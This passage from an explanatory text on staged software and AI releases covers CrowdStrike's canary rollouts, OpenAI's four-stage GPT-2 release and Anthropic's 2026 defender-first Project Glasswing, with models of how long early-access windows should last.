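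A canary release to a handful of machines would almost certainly have caught this fault, because a machine with the new file crashed the next time Windows reported a certain kind of routine event. Delta Air Lines, which is suing CrowdStrike, claims that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error, according to ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit*, and CrowdStrike's own technical account supports that claim. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

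### What changed afterwards

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It also began to release pattern files in stages, first to a canary group and then to progressively larger groups, with time at each stage to collect data. Customers can now take the files early, at general release, or later, or refuse them. Meyers testified that CrowdStrike can't override their choice, even for an urgent threat.

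According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), by July 2025 customers could set different update schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems, or keep a machine on one version of the files. The sensor could also detect that a computer was crashing repeatedly and switch it to a safe mode without a technician. The automatic switch addresses the part of the rollback that took ten days.

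Customers who wait are more exposed to new attacks, because their machines lack the latest information about threats. They also rely on others to go first, as developers do in the waiting game. Meyers suggested that an organisation can get around this by putting its test systems in the early group and its critical systems in a later one.

CrowdStrike could have learned from Symantec, a competitor that crashed customers' Windows machines with a faulty update in 2007, as Congressman Eric Swalwell pointed out at the hearing. Symantec then began releasing updates gradually and built a way to restore crashed systems automatically. Seventeen years later, these measures still weren't standard across the industry.

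Microsoft has since begun requiring security companies in its partner programme to update Windows machines in stages and monitor the results, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). A vendor that doesn't meet the requirements loses its partnership and the access that comes with it, Microsoft's David Weston says in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. Security companies had discussed common practices at a summit Microsoft held in September 2024, described in its *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024).

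A common rule also makes a careful vendor less likely to lose customers to one that sends everything out at once. Microsoft can enforce it because every vendor needs access to Windows. But Microsoft also sells its own security software, so it is setting conditions for its competitors.

### Two schedules for different changes

A hospital that kept its critical machines two sensor versions behind was protected from a bad CrowdStrike sensor release but not from the bad pattern file, though it had good reason to expect protection from both. Unless its sensors were older than version 7.11, the file could crash its test machines and its critical machines in the same hour. Staging by the developer and staging by the deployer protect a system only if both cover the change that fails.

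In its lawsuit, Delta Air Lines (2024) alleges that CrowdStrike forced the update even on customers who hadn't enabled automatic updates. A Georgia judge allowed claims of gross negligence and computer trespass to proceed, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, though Delta still has to prove them. Delta's and CrowdStrike's accounts could both be accurate if the setting Delta relied on applied only to new versions of the sensor.

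Microsoft's certification programme had the same gap. It required tests of each new Windows sensor, which CrowdStrike ran with the pattern files current at the time. Because CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 updates a day, the certified combination of sensor and files could be out of date within hours.

Microsoft releases monthly updates to its Defender security software gradually, and customers can then stage the same updates across their own machines. Microsoft suggests that customers update less valuable machines first. This limits the damage from a faulty update, but a hospital's spare laptops may not run the same programs as its booking system, so updating them first may not reveal a fault that would stop the booking system.

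Organizations that deploy AI could have the same problem. A hospital might insist on a fixed version of a model and test each new version for a month. But if the developer can change the model's safety filter or connected tools separately, those changes could still reach every ward at once.

### What a small first group misses

The pattern file skipped the staged rollout, but the miscount of inputs behind the crash had already been through one as part of sensor 7.11, which CrowdStrike used internally and gave to early adopters before general release. The fault then remained on customers' machines for up to 142 days without causing trouble. A longer stage with more machines would not have exposed it, because no pattern yet used the 21st input. The four successful patterns in March and April did not test that input either, yet CrowdStrike cited them as one reason for its confidence in July.

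Small groups are best at catching faults that show up quickly and clearly in ordinary use. Google recommends watching for crashes and failed requests in the first stage, and leaving less clear measures for larger groups. Some faults appear only under particular conditions. For example, if a program slows down only under heavy load, a canary that runs at night will miss the problem. If a single job takes six hours, the canary has to run at least that long for one to finish.

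Frequent releases leave little time for each canary. Google strongly advises running only one at a time, because overlapping canaries make the results hard to interpret. At 10 to 12 updates a day, each canary could run for little more than two hours. That is long enough to catch a fault that crashes Windows almost immediately, but too short to catch one that gradually fills a computer's memory over three days.

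The navigation company Waze expects canaries to prevent about a quarter of all its incidents, according to a rough estimate reported in *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley, 2019). Some incidents have nothing to do with an update, so this figure doesn't mean that canaries miss three-quarters of faulty updates. It is still a large benefit for a precaution that takes fairly little effort.

The slow harms from AI described earlier often don't show up in these measures. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, the server still responds promptly and returns no error.

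## GPT-2 in 2019: releasing a model in four sizes

When OpenAI finished its language model GPT-2 in early 2019, it worried about harms that would happen outside its own systems, such as fake news and spam. It released four versions of the model over nine months, from smallest to largest, and looked for signs of misuse during that time.

### What OpenAI held back

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, and can write whole paragraphs by doing this repeatedly. Its largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, listed four malicious uses the company could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing messages.

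OpenAI released a technical paper and a version of GPT-2 less than a tenth of the full size. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It knew that some researchers could build the same model, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

OpenAI gave no schedule in its February announcement but promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It began calling its approach "staged release" in May, when the second version came out. Synced (2019), an AI news site, reported the final release on 5 November.

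| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes and a first attempt at detecting them |
| August | 774 million | Report on the first six months and a model contract for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

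In August, OpenAI planned to release the full model "in a few months" unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. This was a weak checkpoint because it required only that no bad news arrive.

### Tests between the stages

OpenAI's full account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the intervals between releases were meant for analysing risks and benefits as the models grew. From May, OpenAI shared the two largest versions with outside researchers, and by August four institutions were studying them. Cornell University tested how convincing readers found the text, and the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined the model's biases. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after the model was fine-tuned (trained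 further on specialised text).

In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers at Cornell judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. In November, OpenAI gave average credibility scores out of 10 for three sizes: 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model.

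That reasoning is sound for the last release, because anyone could already use the 774-million version. But if a developer compares each model only with the one before, small increases can add up to a large one. Most of the increase had come with the August release, when OpenAI also said that the credibility research made it more cautious about releasing language models.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, after which it could write propaganda for each ideology. This showed that misuse was feasible, but not that anyone was attempting it.

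In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector of machine-written text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use, but current methods reached only the low to mid-90s. The detector it released in November caught about 95% of the full model's texts. To see why this is too low, suppose that 1% of a million posts are machine-written and that a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so 84% of its alarms would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, 9% of its alarms would be false.

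OpenAI gave the difficulty of detection as a reason to publish the full model, since detectors trained on a larger model's text are more accurate. If it had required detection to meet its August standard before release, the full model would have stayed private. Researchers already had sample texts from the full model, which OpenAI had published in May, but they needed the weights to study fine-tuned versions.

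### Other people's copies

OpenAI's plan depended on what others with similar models did. At first, several followed its example. In May, the software company Hugging Face decided not to release a large conversational model based on GPT-2. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also withheld the large versions of their similar model, Grover. In August, the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, matching the sizes that others had already made public. Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet published a full-size copy. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

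Later that month, two master's students at Brown University published one. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience with language models, and that training took about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google provided. The students adapted Grover's published code, so the Grover team's decision to withhold its large model did little to stop them. They argued that many others could do the same, and that such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

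The students had tried several times to contact OpenAI with technical questions but failed. OpenAI complained in August that it was often unclear whom to approach at other organisations about unreleased models. With a known contact, the two sides could at least have discussed a release date. Once one group had published, the other groups' restraint made little difference, as in the unilateralist's curse.

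Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had made the opposite choice in June. He had also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on computers lent by Google. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he promised to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After people from OpenAI and elsewhere argued with him, he announced on 13 June that he would keep it private.

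Leahy's decision to withhold his copy of GPT-2 is weaker evidence for coordination than it first appears, because the copy turned out to be poor. His *Addendum* reports that on one test GPT-2 had a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 8.63, while his model's was 109.47. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. He still withheld it, partly because someone might have used it as a shortcut to a better model and partly because publishing it would have undermined his message. But he gave up much less than the Brown students would have by withholding theirs, which performed about as well as OpenAI's on most tests.

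### Whether the staging worked

In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

OpenAI could not easily detect misuse of GPT-2. People ran the published models on their own computers, so OpenAI couldn't see what they asked for, and its detector was too inaccurate to search the internet for the results. If OpenAI had a 10% chance of noticing each malicious campaign, its chance of missing all of $m$ independent campaigns would be $0.9^m$. That stays above 5% until $m$ reaches 29, so OpenAI could have found no misuse even if there had been more than two dozen campaigns.

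The observation period was also shorter than nine months for the models that mattered most. When OpenAI reported its clean record, the 774-million-parameter version had been public for less than three months, and OpenAI had not yet released its full model. The Brown students' copy had been available for about as long as the 774-million version, so it provided some evidence about a full-size model, but that evidence came from the same inadequate monitoring.

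Hindsight makes it easier to tell whether a precaution worked or was unnecessary. Jack Clark, who helped write the February announcement, reviewed its predictions five years later in his newsletter, *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He found that all the feared uses eventually occurred, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that they had done less damage than he expected. Misuse spread once products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. The most disruptive use was mass-producing poor-quality text to make money online, which OpenAI hadn't listed.

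The most likely explanation for the clean record is therefore that GPT-2 was too weak and awkward to do much harm. If so, publishing everything in February would probably have been almost as safe. OpenAI couldn't have known this in advance, and its caution may have been reasonable. But the outcome gives almost no evidence that a staged release protects people from a more dangerous model.

By November the delay had also lost most of its protective value. OpenAI acknowledged that other developers had released larger models since August, but it kept to its plan so that the field would have one complete example of a staged release.

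Clark suspects that the slow release even encouraged replication, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The Brown students set out to show that GPT-2 was easy to copy. But Clark also counts Grover as part of this reaction, although its makers at first imitated OpenAI's caution. His argument from cost is stronger. By his rough estimate, training GPT-2 cost $50,000 in 2019 and $250 five years later. If the cost fell steadily, it halved about every eight months, so withholding the model could have delayed replication for only a limited time.

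### Hype and access

Many academics objected to the decision from the first day. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to attract publicity. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its predecessor, with more than ten times the parameters and data. Even on familiar topics, the model produced reasonable text only about half the time.

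A familiar method can still create new risks, however, and GPT-2 set records on seven of the eight language tests in its paper. OpenAI had also predicted in its 2018 charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. The policy therefore predated the model, though OpenAI may still have wanted publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* rejected the comparison with Photoshop, another tool for making fakes, arguing that fakes had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

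Clark now concedes part of the critics' case. OpenAI had tested how readers responded to synthetic news, but it had done no experiments to support some of its other warnings, such as the one about impersonation. Without such evidence, outsiders had little way to tell a serious warning from an advertisement.

The objection about access has held up better than the one about hype. Researchers outside the chosen group couldn't check OpenAI's claims about its largest model or use it in their own work. OpenAI's partnerships and sample texts helped somewhat, but the company still decided who could examine the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering result. The Brown students could also have applied to such a board,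 though they might still have published.

### From larger models to more users

Staged release has never had a very firm definition. In 2019, OpenAI defined it as the gradual release of a family of models, with time to assess each one. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) adds the condition that the developer releases larger models only if it observes no meaningful misuse of the smaller ones. Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, places staged release on a scale from fully closed to fully open systems in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), and describes it as release over a predetermined period. The next release therefore depends on observed misuse under the ethics board paper's definition, and more on elapsed time under Solaiman's. Solaiman also notes that stages have no standard length, and that substantial research on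 social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

Most leading developers have since stopped publishing the weights of their best models, so staged release now usually means widening access to a model hosted on the developer's servers.

A hosted release is reversible because the weights never leave the company. If a problem appears, the developer can close an account, tighten a filter or return everyone to an earlier version. The developer can also check who its customers are, as Schuett and colleagues note. It can't recall published weights, and anyone with a copy can fine-tune it to remove safeguards. Each of the four GPT-2 releases was therefore permanent, and OpenAI could only choose whether to release a larger model.

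Even a hosted release is only partly reversible. Switching off the model doesn't delete propaganda it has already written, and attackers will still know about any software flaws it has found for them. The weights can also leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman, they leaked after 12 days.

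The two kinds of staging also produce different evidence. With GPT-2, everyone, including criminals, could use a weaker model, so OpenAI could in principle learn what people wanted to do with it, but not what they could do with a stronger one. A developer that first gives trusted customers access to a stronger model can learn what those customers can do with it, but not what criminals would want to do with it.

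Staging adds little if the developer's tests reliably find dangerous abilities before release and its safeguards reliably stop misuse. It also adds little if the new model is hardly better than what the public already has, as often happened when models improved in small steps. It is more valuable when tests and safeguards are unreliable and the new model can do something dangerous that older ones couldn't, as with some of the releases of 2026.

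For such a model, the features matter as much as the number of users. A developer could at first withhold fine-tuning, which can weaken safeguards, and the software that lets a model carry out long tasks by itself. Or it could offer them only to trusted customers or to a group small enough to monitor closely. Admitting users slowly achieves much less on its own, and a company short of computers might do that anyway without looking for problems.

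## Claude Mythos Preview: giving defenders access first

OpenAI gave everyone a weak version of GPT-2 first and a stronger one later. In April 2026 Anthropic instead gave the full version of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, to about 50 chosen organisations and withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let companies repair important software before attackers had an equally capable model.

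### Who got access, and when

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) dates the announcement to 7 April. Anthropic said it was hurrying because such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software joined them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, partners use the model through a service run by Anthropic or a cloud company, so they don't hold its weights. Access costs $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits towards these costs and $4 million in donations to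 open-source security organisations.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations have Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more can join, from over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, which has extra safeguards; Mythos 5 goes only to vetted partners |
| August | Anthropic announces plans to build Mythos 5 into existing security products |
| 6 October | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access |

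The June group added power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet its security requirements before receiving access, and estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

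Anthropic never gave an end date for the access window. In May it promised a general release once it had much stronger safeguards against misuse. This checkpoint depended on Anthropic's safeguards, not on how many flaws had been repaired. A hospital outside the programme couldn't tell from this condition whether the release was two months or a year away.

It turned out to be about two months. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards that were both strong and precise enough. It launched Fable 5 a week later. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic's Dianne Penn described the launch as deliberately conservative, so Fable 5 might refuse some legitimate security work. Anthropic apparently settled for safeguards that were broad rather than precise, to the disadvantage of defenders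 without access to Mythos. A US export-control order temporarily suspended both new models that month.

### 271 repairs to Firefox

The best-documented result comes from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Ordinary browsing could trigger a flaw rated high, but that flaw alone may not be enough for an attacker to take over the browser. A takeover usually requires several flaws in combination, and Mozilla generally doesn't test whether an attacker could use a flaw in practice.

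In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, and others tested the fixes and managed the releases.

An earlier collaboration with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. The jump from 22 to 271 overstates the difference between the models, because Mozilla had also greatly improved its methods in between. It had built a system that ran many searches at once, tested each suspected flaw, removed duplicates and passed the rest to the right engineers. When Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla only had to swap in the new model. A partner without such a system would have used up part of its head start building one.

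Mozilla concludes that defenders can now win "decisively". It argues that a program contains a finite number of flaws, and that attackers have had an advantage because they could spend months of expensive human effort to find just one. If a model can find every flaw a skilled person could, defenders can use it to find those flaws cheaply. This is plausible for a browser whose maker has a large security team and can send updates directly to users. The argument also assumes that programmers don't add flaws as fast as they remove them. Mozilla warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, in which case new flaws might appear as fast as defenders could find them.

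Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. This time it published 12 of them within weeks, because it wanted other projects to see how good the findings were and start their own searches. Mozilla didn't say in either of its accounts how many users had installed Firefox 150 by then.

### Reports pile up faster than patches

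In its first weeks, the programme found far more flaws than people could repair. The May update of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic does not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had repaired.

The record is better for open-source software, where Anthropic ran its own search and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduced the first count in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for November.

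| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. At that patching rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

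The patch rate was low in May partly because most reports were only weeks old. By November, every report from the May count was at least 164 days old, so this no longer explained a low rate. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 reports, 61% of the reports would still have been unpatched long after the usual 90 days.

The true share of repaired flaws is probably somewhat higher than these figures suggest. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers also decline to fix some real bugs, such as those in code attackers can't normally reach, and Anthropic can miss unannounced patches. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that many earlier reports were duplicates, which the company removed from the November totals. But false alarms alone are unlikely to explain the backlog, because outside firms confirmed 94% of the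 findings they reviewed.

Mythos Preview's severity ratings have been less reliable than its findings. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that it rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as that serious. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list and found that another company, AISLE, had discovered and fixed one of the flaws well before Anthropic reported it.

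Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. This average excludes flaws that were still unpatched, and because the programme was only a few weeks old, it could include only quick patches. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them, and some had asked it to slow down.

Companies that repaired their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model. That is more than three times the 629 open-source patches on the dashboard in November. The flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic attributes most of the difference to who makes the repairs, since open-source projects usually depend on volunteers who must first receive and check a stranger's report. If so, the defenders' head start depends less on the quality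 of the model than on whether its users can change the code.

The dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, so it doesn't show how many users have installed it. Anthropic notes that a release doesn't guarantee wide installation. A hospital that uses the software remains exposed to the flaw until it installs the fix.

### A race between defender and attacker

Landolt and colleagues provide a way to calculate how long such an access window should last. In their model, a developer with a new AI model chooses a window of $W$ one-week rounds. The defender gets the new AI model immediately, while the attacker must use the previous one until the window closes.

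The attacker and defender then race over the same flaws for 48 rounds. Each takes one action per round, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has. The defender needs four successful actions (find the flaw, then write, test and release a patch), and users install the patch over the next nine rounds. The attacker needs only two, or one if it works from a public patch. It can then attack every round, and each attack causes the defender a loss equal to the share of users without the patch.

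Landolt and colleagues solve the race backwards, starting in the last round and working out what each side would do in every situation. This gives the defender's welfare $u$ for each possible window, which is always negative because it consists of losses. The developer then chooses the window with the highest payoff,

$$U(W)=u(W)-0.05\,W,$$

where 0.05 is the assumed cost of withholding the new model for one more round.

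When both sides always have the same model, better models don't help the defender much. As both move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks rise from 0.27 to 0.34 per round, while the defender's welfare barely changes, from $-13.79$ to $-13.22$. If only the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has Opus 4.6, welfare rises to $-9.47$ and attacks fall to 0.26 per round.

The paper's success rates show why. An action that succeeds with probability $\kappa$ takes $1/\kappa$ rounds on average, so adding the averages for each step gives the expected time for a single flaw. The table adds them up for an attacker who doesn't use the patch.

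| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Rounds until the patch is released | Rounds until the attacker is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 34.7 | 39.3 |
| o4-mini | o4-mini | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

If both sides get Mythos Preview at the same time, the attacker is ready three rounds before the patch. With the early-access window for defenders, the patch is ready one and a half rounds before the attacker. The attacker can still do damage after that, because most users haven't installed the patch yet.

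Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to its having fewer steps, but judging by the table, this is only part of the explanation. The attacker also had fewer steps with GPT-4o, yet the defender was faster on average. The attacker became faster with Mythos Preview because the estimated chance of preparing an attack rose more than sixfold from GPT-4o, while the estimated chance of testing a patch successfully only tripled. The case against equal access therefore depends on these estimates as well as on the number of steps.

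### Twenty-four weeks in theory and in practice

With two flaws, the developer's payoff is highest at a window of 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with immediate release, this window raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 and gives the developer a delay penalty of 1.20. The $-9.47$ figure appears to be for a defender who keeps the advantage for all 48 rounds, which would raise welfare by 3.75. The 24-round window therefore provides 93% of that benefit in half the time, and extending it to 48 rounds would add less benefit than the extra delay would take away.

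With a single flaw, the best window is only 12 rounds, which is consistent with the averages in the table. The patch is released after about ten rounds and reaches everyone nine rounds later, in round 19. An attacker who has made no progress by round 12 gets the new model then and needs another seven rounds, so the attacker is also ready in round 19. A second flaw nearly doubles the work for a defender who can do only one thing per round.

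Counted from 7 April, the 12-week window would have closed on 30 June and the 24-week window on 22 September. The actual window is harder to measure because it depends on the safeguards on Fable 5, which came out after nine weeks. If attackers could get around them from the start, the head start was shorter than either recommendation. If the safeguards held, the window was still open after 26 weeks, on 6 October, when Anthropic was still vetting everyone who wanted the full abilities. Landolt and colleagues' model doesn't include a release with safeguards, which they leave to future work.

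The head start also varied between defenders. A water company that joined on 2 June missed the first eight weeks and had the model for only one week before the public got Fable 5.

### What the calculation depends on

Nobody has measured how often an AI model completes each step of a repair or an attack in a week, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate these weekly probabilities. It played five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and made a separate estimate as each one from the same benchmark results. To test the outcome, the team drew 150 random sets of rates for each new model, based on how much the five personas' estimates differed. Giving defenders first access was best in 80% to 95% of the draws.

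That test covers disagreement within the panel, but five personas of one model probably share many of its errors. If GPT-5.1's estimate of how a benchmark score translates into a week's work is wrong, all five personas' estimates will be wrong in a similar way, and the random draws won't reveal the error.

The results for older AI models give more reason for doubt. With a single flaw, the median recommended window for the step from GPT-4o to o4-mini is 25 weeks, twice as long as for Mythos Preview, and the predicted welfare gain is nearly twice as large. Few people would argue that o4-mini needed a longer delay than Mythos Preview. The model seems more useful for explaining why a head start helps than for identifying which releases need one.

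It also assumes that a better AI model speeds up every step of a repair. In the paper's sensitivity test, the speed of writing and testing patches affected the defender's welfare most. Anthropic's dashboard shows that work has piled up at those steps because people have to do them. If Mythos Preview helps the defender only to find flaws, and writing and testing patches stay at the speed of Opus 4.6, the patch takes 11.8 rounds and the attacker takes 11.7, so the defender loses its lead.

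The cost of delay is a guess. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and chose 0.05 from the part of the range where a limited window is best, so their finding that one is best reflects that choice. On their welfare figures, if the cost were below about 0.01 per round, holding the model back for all 48 rounds would be better than for 24. Above 0.145, immediate release would be better than the 24-round window, though a shorter window might be better than both. Giving defenders access first was best at every cost they examined, so the guess mainly affects how long the window should last.

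The developer in the model also values the defender's welfare as much as its own income, and Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a real company may choose too short a window. A developer that gave the defender's losses only a third of that weight would put the benefit of waiting 24 weeks at 1.16 and the cost at 1.20, so it would release the model immediately.

The calculations stop at three flaws because the number of possible situations grows too quickly. Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws. Going from one flaw to two doubled the window, but that pattern isn't a reliable guide to thousands of flaws because a company can have many people making repairs at once, as Mozilla did.

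Finally, the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got with each flaw, and can use this to choose what to repair and when to release a patch. Landolt and colleagues argue that this overstates the defender's strength but doesn't affect the choice of release, because the protection comes from the difference in AI models. That seems reasonable for deciding whether to have a window, but a defender who can't see the attacker's progress will waste time on the wrong flaws and might need a longer window.

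### Making defenders use the time

In Landolt and colleagues' model, the defender always makes the best use of its head start. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, asks what would give the defender a reason to do so. In his model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one. A head start gives the bank time to repair flaws before the attacker can start searching. The bank's liability, which is the share of the harm it must pay for, determines how hard it works during that time.

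One might expect full liability to be best, but it can make the bank spend too much, because an attacker that expects the flaws to disappear will hurry. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose one flaw is left. The bank works at speed $b$ and the attacker at speed $a$, so the attacker finds the flaw first with probability $a/(a+b)$. If a breach is worth 1 to the attacker and searching costs $a^2/3$ per unit of time, its expected gain is

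$$\frac{a-a^2/3}{a+b},$$

which is highest when $a=\sqrt{b^2+3b}-b$. With $b=1$ the attacker chooses $a=1$, and the chance of a breach is 50%. If the bank doubled its speed and the attacker didn't react, the chance would fall to 33%. But the attacker now has less time and speeds up to 1.16, so the chance falls only to 37%.

Suppose a breach causes harm of 100 and doubling its speed costs a bank 15. If the bank pays for all the harm and assumes the attacker's speed won't change, it expects to save about 17, so it spends the 15. It actually saves only 13, less than it spent. If it had to pay for only 85% of the harm, it would expect to save about 14 and wouldn't double its speed.

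During an access window the attacker can't respond in this way, because it doesn't have the model yet. Gans therefore finds that liability should be at least as high when the window is longer, and that full liability is best if the window is long enough. But delaying wider access also postpones its benefits, so a shorter window with partial liability can be better. The more valuable wide access is, the stronger the case for both a shorter window and weaker liability.

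Gans also finds that faster search for both sides makes staged access worthwhile in more situations but doesn't necessarily lengthen the window. A second simplified calculation shows why. A flaw survives a window of $w$ weeks with probability $e^{-bw}$. If a surviving flaw causes an expected loss of $L$ and each week of delay costs $c$, the total cost $Le^{-bw}+cw$ is lowest at

$$w=\frac{\ln(bL/c)}{b},$$

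or at zero if $bL$ is no larger than $c$. If both sides search twice as fast, $L$ stays the same, because each is as likely as before to find the flaw first. The table uses $L=50$ and $c=1$.

| Bank's search speed per week | Best window |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | None |
| 0.04 | 17 weeks |
| 0.10 | 16 weeks |
| 0.20 | 12 weeks |
| 0.40 | 7 weeks |

When search is slow, the bank finds too little in a week to justify the delay. Somewhat faster search makes a window worthwhile, and even faster search lets the bank finish sooner. The table leaves out the time needed to install repairs. A bank can install them quickly on its own systems, but if a patch takes nine weeks to reach users, the window has to cover those weeks however fast the search is.

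Gans derives these results for a bank that starts with few flaws, so they may not carry over to software with thousands. They still point to something missing from Glasswing. Anthropic's June announcement sets security requirements for new partners but mentions no deadline or penalty for a partner that finds flaws and doesn't fix them.

### Defenders outside the programme

By June about 200 organisations had access to the model or were about to get it. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools. Independent researchers who search for flaws in return for rewards also lacked access. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Glasswing, points out that they had to use considerably weaker tools, because Mythos Preview was far better at finding flaws than any public model. The R Street Institute, an American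 think tank, objects that banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable while they wait for access.

Anthropic can reply that the partners' repairs protect many people who never use the model. Everyone who updates Firefox benefits from Mozilla's 271 fixes. The hospital in the earlier example benefits only if a partner makes its software. If a small company wrote the booking system, perhaps nobody in the programme has looked at it. The hospital also has more patches to install for everything else. Palo Alto Networks, for example, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release.

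Anthropic has also tried to help outsiders without giving them Mythos Preview. It offers Claude Security to its business customers, and by August it was planning to build Mythos 5 into products that security teams already use, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic also began a grant programme to pay for open-source patches. Given the dashboard's figures, paying for patches may help outsiders more than widening access to the model.

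### Leaks and rivals

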